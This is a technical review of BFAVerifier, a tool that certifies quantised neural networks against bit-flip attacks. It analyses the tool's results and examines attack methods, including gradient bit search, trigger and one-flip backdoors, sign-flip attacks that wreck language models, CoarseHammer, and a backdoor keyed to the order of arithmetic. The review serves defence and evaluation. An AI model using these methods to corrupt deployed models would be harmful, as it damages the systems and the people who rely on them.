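The speedup is about 33-fold at 8 bits but only 5-fold at 4 bits, roughly as expected from the number of analyses each method needs. Over the three flip limits, the naive method needs 8 + 36 + 162 = 206 analyses for each 8-bit parameter in each region. The first stage starts with two intervals per limit, so it needs six analyses if no interval has to be split, and 206/6 is about 34. A 4-bit parameter needs 4 + 10 + 15 = 29 naive analyses, and 29/6 is about 5.

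The faster method lost almost no precision. At every setting, 0.00% of the sampled parameters were proved safe by the naive method but not by the first stage. Without halving the intervals, the first stage would have missed up to 0.59% of the parameters. Halving them added only about 5% to the computing time.

This comparison certified no network in full, because it checked only a small sample of the parameters. In the largest network, it checked 1,110 of 6.06 million. The sample also heavily overrepresents biases. In a network with five layers of 100 neurons, biases make up 46% of the sample but only 0.4% of all parameters.

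### The effect of a wider region

The same sample shows how the radius affects the share of unknown parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Flips allowed | Radius 0 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.45% | 2.02% | 4.05% |
| 4 | up to 4 | 1.93% | 2.57% | 4.85% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.97% | 1.59% | 3.78% |
| 8 | up to 4 | 1.59% | 2.33% | 4.78% |

The radius affects the share more than the number of flips does. For 8-bit parameters, the share is 0.97% with one flip at radius 0. Allowing four flips at that radius raises it to 1.59%, while widening the region to radius 4 with one flip raises it to 3.78%.

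At radius 0, the region is a single input, so every neuron has one exact value. DeepPoly's upper and lower bounds are therefore equal, and the naive check is exact apart from rounding. The first stage left the same parameters unknown as the naive check did, so practically all of them are real vulnerabilities. At radius 2 or 4, the unknown parameters also include false alarms.

A flip that changes the answer at the central image also breaks every region around that image. So if Zhang and colleagues sampled the same parameters at each radius, at least 0.97 of the 3.78 percentage points, or about a quarter, are real weaknesses. The other 2.81 points could be weaknesses elsewhere in the region or false alarms. This test can't separate the two because Zhang and colleagues did not run the exact solver on the sample.

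### Whole networks with 100 neurons per layer

In their full checks, Zhang and colleagues ran both stages of BFAVerifier and assumed the attacker could corrupt any weight or bias. They say in their introduction that the tool can verify the absence of attacks for most of the benign networks in their benchmark. That is true of the ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer, where it proved 85% of the tasks. It proved only 43% of the tasks they report in detail for smaller MNIST networks and 8% of those for collision avoidance.

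The networks with 100 neurons per layer have three or five hidden layers and up to 129,900 parameters. Combining both depths and both bit-widths gives 240 tasks at each radius.

| Radius | Proved by first stage | Proved by solver | Falsified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 228 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 125 | 16 | 11 | 88 |

"Falsified" means the solver found a counterexample. All 88 time-outs are at radius 4. For example, with 4-bit parameters and up to four flips, the first stage proved all 40 tasks at radius 0 and 38 at radius 2, but only 19 at radius 4. Of the remaining 21, the solver proved three, falsified two and ran out of time on 16.

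When the radius grows from 2 to 4, the number of proofs falls from 232 to 141, while known failures rise only from 8 to 11. Most of the cases that can no longer be proved are undecided, so the results show little about how much more vulnerable these networks become in the larger region.

The flips are probably one reason why the solver is slow. In the 8-bit tests at radius 4 with up to four flips, the first stage proved 99.4% of parameters safe on average, leaving about 720 per task. It fully proved 18 of the 40 tasks, so the other 22 must average around 1,300 unproved parameters each. Each parameter has 162 possible corrupted values, so a program that lists them all needs more than 200,000 yes-or-no variables just to describe the flip. The wider region also lets more neurons switch on and off. The solver's average times were 3 to 7 seconds at radius 2, when it was needed, and 5 to 25 minutes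 at radius 4.

Zhang and colleagues also let the solver run for up to four hours on the unsolved tasks. It solved some of them, and the number of proofs grew faster than the number of counterexamples, but many of the 88 must have remained unsolved.

Reusing earlier answers would settle at least one of the unresolved tasks without another solver run. In the 4-bit tests at radius 4, the solver falsified three tasks with up to two flips but only two with up to four. An attacker who may flip four bits can also flip just two, so the third task must fail at the higher limit too, but the solver ran out of time before finding the counterexample again.

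The summary table in the February 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues wrongly lists all 360 tasks for the network with three layers of 100 neurons as solved. The same row has 302 proofs by the first stage, 14 by the solver, 10 counterexamples and 34 time-outs, so 326 were solved. The totals in their more detailed table match only if 326 is correct. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages* in April 2025. The code and benchmarks are public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication.

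### Smaller and larger networks

BFAVerifier reached a verdict on all 2,160 tasks for networks with 10, 30 or 50 neurons per layer. Many of those verdicts are counterexamples, so Zhang and colleagues can't be right that it "successfully verifies the absence of BFAs" for all the tasks. They give a full breakdown only for 8-bit parameters, radius 0 and a single flip, the mildest 8-bit setting they tested.

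| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Parameters | Tasks proved | Tasks falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 | 47,360 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 28,480 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 20 |

The tool proved 51 of these 120 tasks and falsified 69. In three of the six networks, a single well-chosen flip could change the answer on every image tested. A high percentage of safe parameters doesn't rule this out. In the network with five layers of 50 neurons, the first stage proved 99.9% of the parameters safe, but the remaining 0.1% was enough to break all 20 tasks.

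In four of the 51 proofs, the first stage left some parameters unknown, and the solver then proved that no attack exists. This is puzzling because at radius 0 the first stage should be exact apart from rounding, so any parameter it can't prove safe should be vulnerable. Perhaps some flips leave the margin so close to zero that the first stage's protection against rounding errors prevents a proof. The solver could also have missed a real attack because of its own rounding or a mistake in the encoding. Running each corrupted network on the image would show within seconds whether an attack exists, as there are only eight flips to try per unknown parameter.

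A verifier isn't really needed at radius 0, where the region is a single image, because trying each bit flip in turn would take about 14 seconds even with 129,900 parameters. BFAVerifier's first stage took an average of 12 minutes on the two networks with 100 neurons per layer, so it is worth using only when the region contains more than one input. At radius 2, the first stage took 34 minutes on average, and the flip limit made almost no difference to that time.

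BFAVerifier completed no task within an hour on networks with 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer. Zhang and colleagues mention one task that took about 14 hours, on an 8-bit network with three layers of 512 neurons and 1.2 million parameters, at radius 2 with a single bit flip, but they don't give its result. The largest network with full results therefore has 129,900 parameters.

They blame the number of attack vectors and the size of the programs the solver has to handle. But the first stage alone would exceed the time limit. At radius 2, it took about 17 milliseconds per parameter on the networks with 100 neurons per layer. At that rate, 1.2 million parameters would take 5.6 hours on one graphics processor, and the 6.06 million parameters of the largest network would take 29 hours. Larger networks probably need more time per parameter too. More processors would help, because the analyses are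 independent, but only if the first stage can prove every parameter safe. Otherwise, the solver has to handle a much larger network than any it has completed within the time limit.

### Collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks take a few measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and output one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn in either direction. The standard benchmark has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten safety properties. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepPoly could prove few of the properties even with intact weights, so they switched to retrained networks with the same layout, which give the right advice 86.6% of the time on average. They kept the 55 of the 450 network-property pairs that DeepPoly could prove for the intact network. Testing each pair under three limits on the number of bit flips gave 165 tasks,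 all with 8-bit parameters.

Here the input region is a box that describes a type of encounter, so it has a practical meaning that a radius around an image lacks.

| Encounter | Required advice | Tasks | Proved | Falsified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
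| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Intruder far away | clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

BFAVerifier proved 14 of the 165 tasks, disproved 133 and ran out of time on 18. Almost all the proofs are for distant intruders. When the intruder is directly ahead, flipping one bit is enough to violate the property in at least 32 of the 34 combinations of network and property. Each network covers a different situation, so the required advice differs between them.

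A task is falsified if at least one flip makes the network give advice other than the required one for at least one encounter in the box. The new advice may be another safe turn, so a collision wouldn't necessarily follow. Falsification also doesn't measure how much of the box the flip affects.

These networks are a harder test than the MNIST ones in one respect, because an intact network may have a small margin somewhere in a wide box, and a small change in its output there is enough to make it fail. DeepPoly proved the intact networks correct throughout these boxes, but that gives little information about how large their margins are. Zhang and colleagues don't report the margins, so it is unclear how much of the difference they explain.

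The solver usually found the counterexamples quickly, averaging 45.3 seconds or less for each of the five kinds of required advice in close encounters. The first stage took about six minutes per task. Halving the intervals helped here too, reducing the number of time-outs from 25 to 18.

### Which parameters are most vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues counted the unknown parameters in each layer and called these parameters vulnerable. The proportion was higher in the earlier layers of the ACAS Xu networks, while the middle layers had the most in the small MNIST networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting those layers first. They propose that the early ACAS Xu layers may extract features that the rest of the network depends on, and that the middle MNIST layers may have little redundancy to absorb errors.

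The ACAS Xu pattern may come partly from the method. Bounds get looser with every layer they pass through, so parameters in early layers should be harder to clear in the first stage even if they are no more fragile than later ones. The solver's counterexamples don't correct for this, because each one identifies only a single vulnerable parameter.

The MNIST counts are more reliable because Zhang and colleagues counted at radius 0, where nearly all unknown parameters are real vulnerabilities. But a simpler explanation for the robust first layer is that most pixels in an image of a digit are black, with the value zero, and changing a weight that multiplies zero has no effect. A wider region would weaken this protection slightly, since a black pixel could then take a value of up to 4 out of 255.

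### Bit-width, size and activation function

Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks with fewer bits per parameter tend to resist bit flips better. On the networks with 100 neurons per layer, the tool proved 314 of 360 tasks at 4 bits and 298 at 8 bits, and found 7 and 13 counterexamples respectively. However, the sample of parameters from all 28 networks suggests the opposite. At radius 0 with one flip, the result was unknown for 1.45% of the 4-bit parameters and 0.97% of the 8-bit ones, and nearly all unknown results at that radius are real vulnerabilities.

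The 8-bit format has a small advantage because a sign flip changes a parameter by 128/127 of the layer's largest value, compared with 8/7 in the 4-bit format. The 4-bit networks also tend to be less accurate, so they may start with smaller margins. But the tests don't establish that either format is safer, because their results disagree and they include only one trained network for each layout and bit-width.

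The evidence that larger networks are more robust is somewhat better. With 8-bit parameters, radius 0 and one flip, BFAVerifier proved all 40 tasks on the networks with 100 neurons per layer, against 51 of 120 on the smaller ones. But size does not reliably predict robustness, since the network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on all 20 images while the one with five layers of 30 passed on all 20. The small and large networks may also differ in training. According to the table captions, Zhang and colleagues used quantisation-aware training for the small networks and quantised the large ones only after training, although their main text describes quantising all of them after training.

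The first stage alone proved 347 of 360 tasks for a sigmoid version of the network with three layers of 100 neurons and 311 for a tanh version, compared with 302 for the ReLU version. Sigmoid probably did best because its slope never exceeds 1/4, so it shrinks a disturbance at each layer, whereas the slopes of tanh and ReLU can reach 1. The remaining 13 sigmoid tasks and 49 tanh tasks are undecided.

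## Can an attacker use the analysis to choose the bits and the input?

Zhang and colleagues remark that attackers may use their tool to find critical bits or parameters to flip, along with an individual input. They don't pursue the point, but it follows from how the second stage works. Any solution of the mixed-integer program gives one parameter, its value after the flip, and an input in the region that the corrupted network gets wrong. The new value determines which bits to flip, because each integer is stored as only one bit pattern. In the one-weight network, a solution changes w from 1 to 5 by flipping the third bit, and gives an input above 0.7.

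If the intact network is certified for a region, no input in that region can fool it, so an attacker who can choose the input must also flip a bit to create one that does. Outside certified regions, altering the input alone is probably easier, since slightly altered inputs fool many intact networks.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The published program accepts any wrong class. To force a particular class t, an attacker would require t to score higher than every other class, which takes one linear inequality for each of the other classes. In a collision-avoidance network that should advise "strong right", this would distinguish a bit flip that produces "weak right" from one that produces "clear of conflict". The narrower program may have no solution even when the original has one, so a defender could use it to rule out the most dangerous mistakes in a network that fails the general property.

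The published program also has no objective, so the solver can stop at the first solution it finds. In the one-weight network, that might be w = 5 with x = 0.701, where the margin is only −0.005 and lowering the input by 0.002 would restore the right answer. An attacker who wants a more reliable error can have the solver maximise the score of class t minus the score of the correct class. In the one-weight network, that gives x = 0.8 and a margin of −0.5. Finding the best solution usually takes longer because the solver must also prove that no better one exists, but the attacker can stop early and use the best solution found so far.

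### Three different aims

BFAVerifier looks for a pair of one attack vector ρ and one input x in the region I. Attackers may want something else.

| Aim | Condition for success | Does BFAVerifier answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some flip and some input | there are a ρ and an x in I with argmax N(x; ρ) ≠ g | yes, directly |
| A flip for one given input x₀ | there is a ρ with argmax N(x₀; ρ) ≠ g | yes, at radius 0, but running the network once per flip is faster |
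| One flip for the whole region | there is a ρ such that argmax N(x; ρ) ≠ g for every x in I | no, unless it proves that no flip breaks any input |

The first and last aims can differ greatly, as in the small network from the first section. In the box where both inputs lie between 0.75 and 1.25, flipping the sign bit of the last output weight lowers the margin to −0.75 or less everywhere, which breaks every input. Flipping the sign bit of the second hidden weight breaks only the inputs with x₂ greater than about 1.62·x₁, a triangle in one corner that covers 0.15% of the box. Both flips are solutions to the program, so the solver may return either.

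The standard bit-flip attacker, who cannot alter inputs, would much prefer a flip that makes the network misclassify every input in the region. To find one, the attacker can run the network at the centre of the region after each possible flip and discard every flip that leaves the answer right. For each remaining flip, a verifier then has to show that no input in the region is classified correctly. DeepPoly can do this if it proves that one other class scores higher than the correct class throughout the region.

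A bit flip that changes the network's answer throughout a region must also change it at the centre. Zhang and colleagues tested the centres alone by setting the radius to 0. They checked 80 combinations of network and image for the ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer, and no single flip changed the answer in any of them. So in these cases no single flip can change the answer throughout a region around the image, whatever the radius. When they allowed up to four flips in one parameter, the answer changed in one combination.

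### One attack against a list of parameters

An attacker can search less carefully than a defender, because the attacker needs only one counterexample and the defender has to rule out all of them. A defender who leaves out a parameter without proof has no certificate. An attacker can give the solver a few hundred promising parameters and ignore the rest, which at worst means missing some attacks. The attacker also doesn't need sound bounds or protection against rounding errors, because running the corrupted network once will show whether a solution works.

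When a proof fails, the defender still has the list of unknown parameters. If the hardware reliably prevents flips in all of them, the region is certified against attacks on one parameter without the slow second stage. The list also helps an attacker, because it usually removes more than 98% of the parameters from the search.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a list might contain 0.01% of a network's parameters, but most of their results don't support a figure that low. For the collision-avoidance networks, the average share of unknown parameters ranged from about 0.1% to 2.0%, depending on the property. For the 8-bit MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, it was 0.6% at radius 4 with up to four flips. The 0.01% figure is plausible for the same MNIST networks at radius 0, where the list was almost always empty. It may also hold in some cases where they report 99.9% of parameters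 as safe, if they rounded down to get that number.

Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, also put vulnerable bits at less than 0.01% of the total, but their supporting measurement is of program code. They reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a computation library. Of these changes, 85 made an image classifier less accurate and another 148 caused crashes or time-outs. Such a count is also too low for a certificate, because it leaves out flips that cause errors only on rare inputs.

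Each list holds for only one region, so protecting several regions means protecting every parameter on any of their lists. One of the collision-avoidance networks is tested on three properties, for which the lists average 0.3%, 0.5% and 2.0% of the parameters. The network has about 13,300 parameters, so lists of average length would contain roughly 40, 67 and 266 of them. The combined list would have between 266 and 373 parameters, depending on how much the three overlap.

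For the MNIST networks at radius 4, each of 20 images has a list containing 0.6% of the parameters, so the combined list could contain anywhere from 0.6% to 12% of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlap. If the same parameters are vulnerable for most inputs, the combined list will soon stop growing as inputs are added and the defender will have few parameters to protect, but if different inputs depend on different parameters, the defender may end up protecting most of the network.

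Computing the lists also takes a long time. On the networks with 100 neurons per layer, the first stage would need about 236 days on one graphics processor to cover the regions of radius 2 around the 10,000 MNIST test images. Those regions would still contain only a tiny fraction of the images the network might receive.

### Searching by gradient

Attackers could choose bits effectively long before BFAVerifier. The 2019 search by Rakin, He and Fan ranks bits by gradient, without needing a region of inputs or a proof.

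If the error changes with a weight at the rate G, then by the two's complement formula it changes with bit q at the rate

2^(q−1)·Δ·G for an ordinary bit, and −2^(Q−1)·Δ·G for the sign bit

A bit can only flip to its opposite value, so a flip helps the attacker only if that change raises the error. Suppose a weight is stored as 01010101, or 85, and the error grows as the weight increases. Flipping the sign bit would reduce the weight by 128 and so lower the error. The best choice is to flip the sixth bit from the right, which raises the weight by 32. One backward pass through the network computes G, the gradient of the error, for every weight, so ranking the bits takes little compute even with millions of parameters.

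Rakin and colleagues adapted the search to targeted attacks by changing the error that it measures. One version sends inputs from all classes to a chosen class, and another does this only for inputs from one source class. A stealthy version adds a second term to the objective, so that it minimises

(error relative to class t, on inputs from the source class) + (error relative to the true class, on all other inputs)

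These attacks come close to the third aim in the table, since one set of flips has to work on many inputs. But they use an average over sampled inputs instead of covering every input. The attacker then measures a success rate on test images, which is enough for an attack but proves nothing about untested inputs.

The same replacement makes the search much faster than a verifier. The search runs the network on a batch of inputs and follows gradients, as the combined attack by Tsai and colleagues does, whereas BFAVerifier has to bound the output for every input in the region.

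### Attacks that use a trigger

Some attackers choose the flips together with a pattern that they will later add to inputs. This pattern, the trigger, has to work on many inputs, and the network should behave normally without it. The attacker looks for an attack vector ρ and a trigger τ such that

N(x + τ; ρ) predicts class t for nearly every x, and N(x; ρ) predicts the true class for nearly every x

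A counterexample from BFAVerifier is much weaker, because it is a single input and may not help the attacker with other inputs. The program could in principle search for a trigger that works on, say, 100 images by including one copy of the network per image, with the same flip and trigger in every copy. But that would multiply the number of neurons in the program by 100, and the solver already ran out of time on many single-copy programs at radius 4.

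Published trigger attacks use faster methods. According to Yan and colleagues, an attack called TBT selects the neurons in the last layer that most influence the prediction and designs a trigger that activates them. It then flips bits so that those neurons make the network predict the target class. ProFlip searches all the layers for bits to flip, ranking values by their influence on the output.

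Trigger attacks have usually needed many more flips than BFAVerifier's default limit allows, but a limit of one parameter no longer excludes them. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) puts the typical number at up to about 100 for quantised networks. It also cites a first backdoor that needs only one flip in a full-precision network, apparently the 2025 attack OneFlip. Li et al. created a backdoor with one flip in a quantised network, as the first section described.

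A region certificate may still miss attacks that use a trigger. A trigger can change a patch of pixels completely, while the regions in the MNIST tests allow each pixel to change by at most 4 grey levels out of 255. An image with such a trigger lies outside the certified region around the original, so the network could have a certificate for the original image and still respond to the trigger. To rule out a known trigger, the defender would have to define regions that include images with that trigger.

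*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* proposes using a physical fault to activate a backdoor already in the network, rather than to create one. The fault occurs during use and corrupts either the input image or a value inside the network. If it corrupts an internal value, the input contains nothing unusual and no stored parameter changes, so the property that BFAVerifier checks doesn't cover the attack.

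### Flipping sign bits without any data

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows that an attacker may need little analysis. The simplest attack in the paper reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, changing at most one weight per convolutional filter. The attacker must know the weights and be able to change them, but uses no data and never runs the network.

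The reasoning comes from pruning, the removal of unimportant weights. Near the end of training, the error is close to a minimum, so small changes to a weight θ have almost no first-order effect on it. The second-order effect of changing θ to −θ is about

½·(2θ)²·H = 2·θ²·H

where H measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. If H is similar for all the weights in a layer, reversing the largest weight does the most damage. This is an approximation for small changes, and reversing a large weight is a big change, so the evidence for the rule is mainly experimental.

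The restriction to early layers matters because a disturbance there passes through the whole network. In ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier whose largest weights are in its later layers, reversing the single largest weight anywhere reduced accuracy by only 0.13%. Reversing the largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. (These are shares of the original accuracy, as are the figures below.)

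A second version runs one forward and one backward pass on a random input and combines each weight's size with its gradient. Galil and colleagues compare both versions with earlier attacks on 8-bit networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Each cell gives the number of flips and the loss of accuracy.

| Network | Gradient search with real data | Largest early weights | With one pass on a random input |
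|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 17 flips, 99.7% | 3 flips, 99.9% | 2 flips, 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 flips, 90.9% | 5 flips, 99.3% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

The comparison may be too favourable to the new attacks if memory uses two's complement. The attacks' algorithm replaces θ with −θ, which takes one flip in floating-point storage because the sign has its own bit. In 8-bit two's complement, flipping the sign bit of 127 gives −1, and reaching −127 takes seven flips. If the quantised tests followed the algorithm literally, some of the flip counts are too low for the networks that BFAVerifier checks. The argument for choosing large weights is also weaker in two's complement, because flipping the sign bit of any weight in a layer changes that weight by the same 128 steps.

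The attack also works on some language models. Two sign flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on a set of 50 mathematics questions from 78% to zero, while 27 random sign flips left it at 70%.

These results look far worse than those on MNIST. One likely reason is that a single bit flip in a convolutional filter can disturb thousands of values. In the fully connected networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, a flip directly disturbs only one neuron, so their certificates are weak evidence about convolutional networks.

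### Protecting the weights that attackers choose

Galil and colleagues also use their ranking for defence. They protect the highest-ranked weights, suggesting extra copies or error-correcting codes as ways to do so, and then run the 2019 gradient search with up to ten flips.

| Network | Accuracy lost without protection | With about 0.001% of parameters protected | With about 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
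| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

They conclude that protecting 1% stops the attack on every model they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy at that level. The suggested figure of 0.01% is a hundredth of the 1% level and lies between the two levels in the table. The lower level, 0.001%, was clearly too little.

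This defence aims to preserve average accuracy on all inputs against one known search, so an attacker who ranks bits differently may find unprotected ones. A list produced by BFAVerifier covers every allowed flip, including those that no existing search would choose, but only for a small region and one corrupted parameter. A defender could use both, protecting the highest-ranked weights throughout the network and adding the lists for a few regions where an error would be especially dangerous.

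### When would a verifier help an attacker?

A verifier is of little use to an attacker who wants to cause errors on most inputs. Searches that need less compute already reduce large networks to almost zero accuracy with a few bit flips, and BFAVerifier has no full results for networks with more than 129,900 parameters, far fewer than ResNet-50's roughly 25 million.

The analysis could help an attacker find failures that are rare within a region. In the small network, an attacker who makes the flip that breaks 0.15% of the box and then tests 100 random inputs has only about a 14% chance of finding a failure. Following the gradient from the centre also fails, because the first hidden neuron is off there and the margin falls as either input decreases. The search therefore moves to the corner where both inputs are 0.75, and the margin there is still 0.107. The failure is at a different corner,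 and the gradient points towards that corner only once the neuron is on.

The exact program covers both states of the neuron, so it can't miss the failure. A gradient search can also find it by restarting from random points. The neuron is on in 5.7% of the box, so 50 starts would succeed about 95% of the time. The exact program should have a larger advantage when a failure needs an unusual combination of many neurons, which random starts are unlikely to hit, though the solver also takes longest in those cases.

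One search found no published attacks that used a neural-network verifier to choose their bits, but it could have missed some. The closest relative may be TA-LBF, from *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021). It makes the network assign one given input to a chosen class without modifying that input, which is the second aim in the table. Yan and colleagues explain that TA-LBF treats the choice of bits as an integer program, much as BFAVerifier does. It then splits the program into easier parts and solves them in turn. This method can find a successful attack quickly, but when it finds none, an attack may still exist.

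## What can still go wrong on a deployed system that holds a certificate?

A BFAVerifier certificate is a theorem about a neural network whose parameters are small integers, evaluated in exact arithmetic, when an attacker can change one of those parameters. The theorem stays true after deployment, but it protects the running system only if the system meets these assumptions.

### More than one corrupted parameter

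Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to one parameter because flipping several chosen bits is slow and seldom works. But CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, can use any flip in a small group of parameters that the model stores at high precision. It was tested on six image and speech networks and four language models, in simulations where every attempted flip succeeded. It reduced each of the ten models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run took 2 to 4 flips on four of the networks, 14 on ResNet50 and 24 on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most of the ten.

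The attack also worked on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer. In one configuration, it flipped an average of 3 to 67 bits in the targeted parameters, depending on the model. ResNet50's median accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%, and all four language models fell to 25% on a multiple-choice test, the score expected from random guessing.

A certificate fails if even one input in the region gets a wrong answer, so breaking it will often take fewer bit flips than reducing the model's accuracy to chance. But if even two parameters can be corrupted, checking every case one by one is feasible only for the smallest networks. The default certificate is still useful against faults that occur one at a time, such as those caused by stray radiation, and against attackers whose hardware limits them to one flip.

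A certificate also applies only to the parameter values that the verifier analysed. Some operators keep training a deployed model on the data it receives, and they would have to run the verifier again after each update. When Abumandour and colleagues trained their six image and speech networks for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data), up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights changed. The extra training gave little protection against the attack. With up to four bit flips per epoch, accuracy still fell to chance in every run on four of the six networks.

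### Biases with 32 bits

In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues verify, a layer's biases have the same bit-width and step size as its weights, so a single flip moves an 8-bit bias by at most 128 steps. Many deployed networks instead do their arithmetic in integers. Each neuron adds up products of 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs in a 32-bit register, and its bias is a 32-bit integer on the same scale as that total. One unit on this scale is worth

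s = (step size of the weights) × (step size of the inputs)

and flipping the bit in position q changes the bias by s·2^(q−1), for q up to 32.

If the inputs lie between −127 and 127 steps, flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes the neuron's total by at most 128 × 127 = 16,256 units. Flipping the 15th-lowest bit of the 32-bit bias changes it by 16,384, so 18 of the 32 possible bias flips change the total by more than any single weight flip can. A bias flip also changes the total on every input, whereas a weight flip has no effect when the value the weight multiplies is zero. This helps explain why Abumandour and colleagues found bias flips so much more damaging than weight flips.

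Language models have a similar weakness. Files for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store the normalisation weights, which rescale the values passing between layers, as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping a bit in the exponent of one of these numbers can change it by many orders of magnitude.

BFAVerifier's first stage would need wider intervals to cover 32-bit biases, but Zhang and colleagues say the second stage needs no modification. Flipping one bit of a bias stored as 0 gives a power of two from 1 to 2^30, or −2^31 if it is the sign bit. The positive values would form one interval from 1 to 2^30. The next ReLU then needs straight-line bounds over a range of about a billion units, and those bounds will be very loose.

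Halving the interval helps less for biases than for weights. Because each value is twice the previous one, a cut at the midpoint separates only the largest value from the rest, so the search tries the flips almost one by one. That is practical for single flips because a network has few biases. But with up to four flips, a 32-bit bias has 41,448 possible corrupted values, compared with 162 for an 8-bit one, and the mixed-integer program needs a 0/1 variable for each possible value.

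Such wide ranges can also cause solver errors. Solvers usually treat a variable as an integer if it is within about 0.00001 of a whole number. If s is 0.0001, a flip can raise a neuron's upper limit u above 100,000. The constraint h ≤ u·d then allows a neuron that should be off to output about 1 when d is 0.00001. The solver could therefore return a false counterexample, which running the network once would expose.

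Many of these flips are probably harmful, and better bounds can't certify a network that really fails. In a neuron with 784 inputs, the weighted inputs add up to at most 784 × 127 × 127, or about 12.6 million units. Flipping any of the top eight bits of the bias changes the total by at least 16.8 million. If the bias was small, the neuron then stays on or off for every input.

Integer hardware limits the damage somewhat, because it clips each layer's output to 8 bits. A flip that forces a neuron fully on makes it output its maximum, c, and one that forces it off makes it output 0. A verifier that modelled the clipping could therefore cover all such flips by checking just these two constant outputs. BFAVerifier has no rule for clipping, and it would also have to model the rounding between layers, which methods based on linear bounds handle badly.

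### Can the verifier leave out cells that don't flip?

On a typical memory module, a verifier saves little work by ignoring the cells that Rowhammer can't flip, because the attacker may be able to choose where in memory the network is stored. But the rate of bit flips varies widely between modules, from 0.11 to 2,065 per million bits in the survey of 40 modules that Abumandour and colleagues cite.

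On the least vulnerable of those modules, excluding the safe cells would remove most of the list. A gibibyte of memory contains 262,144 pages, and the chance that at least one of them has a flippable cell at a given position is about 2.8%, so an attacker limited to that gibibyte could reach only about one parameter bit in 36.

The remaining bits can still be enough for an attack. Abumandour and colleagues model a module with only 0.01 flippable bits per million, less than a tenth of the lowest measured rate. An attacker who needs one exact bit succeeds with probability 0.0026, but one who can use any bit of the high-precision parameters succeeds with probability between 0.948 and 1, depending on the network. In their model, reaching 0.948 takes only about 1,100 suitable bits per page, the equivalent of 35 biases.

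A map of safe cells is also hard to rely on. It describes one memory module, while a developer may ship the same network to thousands of machines. Flip rates depend on how the tester accesses the memory, so a cell that does not flip in today's tests may flip under a better access pattern. A cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 is safe while it holds a 0, but a weight update may store a 1 there.

### The order of additions

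Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of each operation, so the order of a sum can change its value. In 32-bit floating point, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. In 64-bit floating point, both orders give 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two meanings of "sound". Theoretically sound bounds enclose the exact result, while practically sound bounds enclose whatever the deployed program computes. They prove that interval methods are practically sound if they use the same precision, rounding and order of operations as a deterministic deployed program, but there is no such guarantee if the order is unknown.

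Researchers gave an MNIST network an extra neuron that detects a particular order or precision of arithmetic and switches on a backdoor. On one graphics processor, one version of this network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it received ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it received one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested caught that version but missed two others, one that reacts to precision and one that reacts to a rare order of addition. The rare order didn't occur in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried.

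The tests included DeepPoly, which BFAVerifier builds on, but not BFAVerifier itself. They show what a dishonest supplier could hide, but they are weak evidence about ordinary networks, where there is no reason to place a weight of 2^24 next to a weight of 1. A single 8-bit layer couldn't store both weights, because its largest parameter is at most 127 times its smallest non-zero one, although earlier layers could supply the large values.

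For an ordinary network, a simple allowance for rounding should be enough. By a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n products in 32-bit floating point gives, in any order, an error of at most about

n × 6 × 10^−8 × (sum of the absolute values of the products)

With 784 inputs, the rounding error is at most about 0.005% of the sum of absolute values, so a verifier could widen each neuron's range by this amount and lose little precision. It could then no longer certify the network whose backdoor depends on a rare order of addition. That network's detector neuron adds 512 ones, a huge number and the negative of that number. The true sum is 512, but the allowance for rounding error is about 1,000, so the widened range includes the value that triggers the backdoor. The allowance has to match the lowest precision that the deployed program uses.

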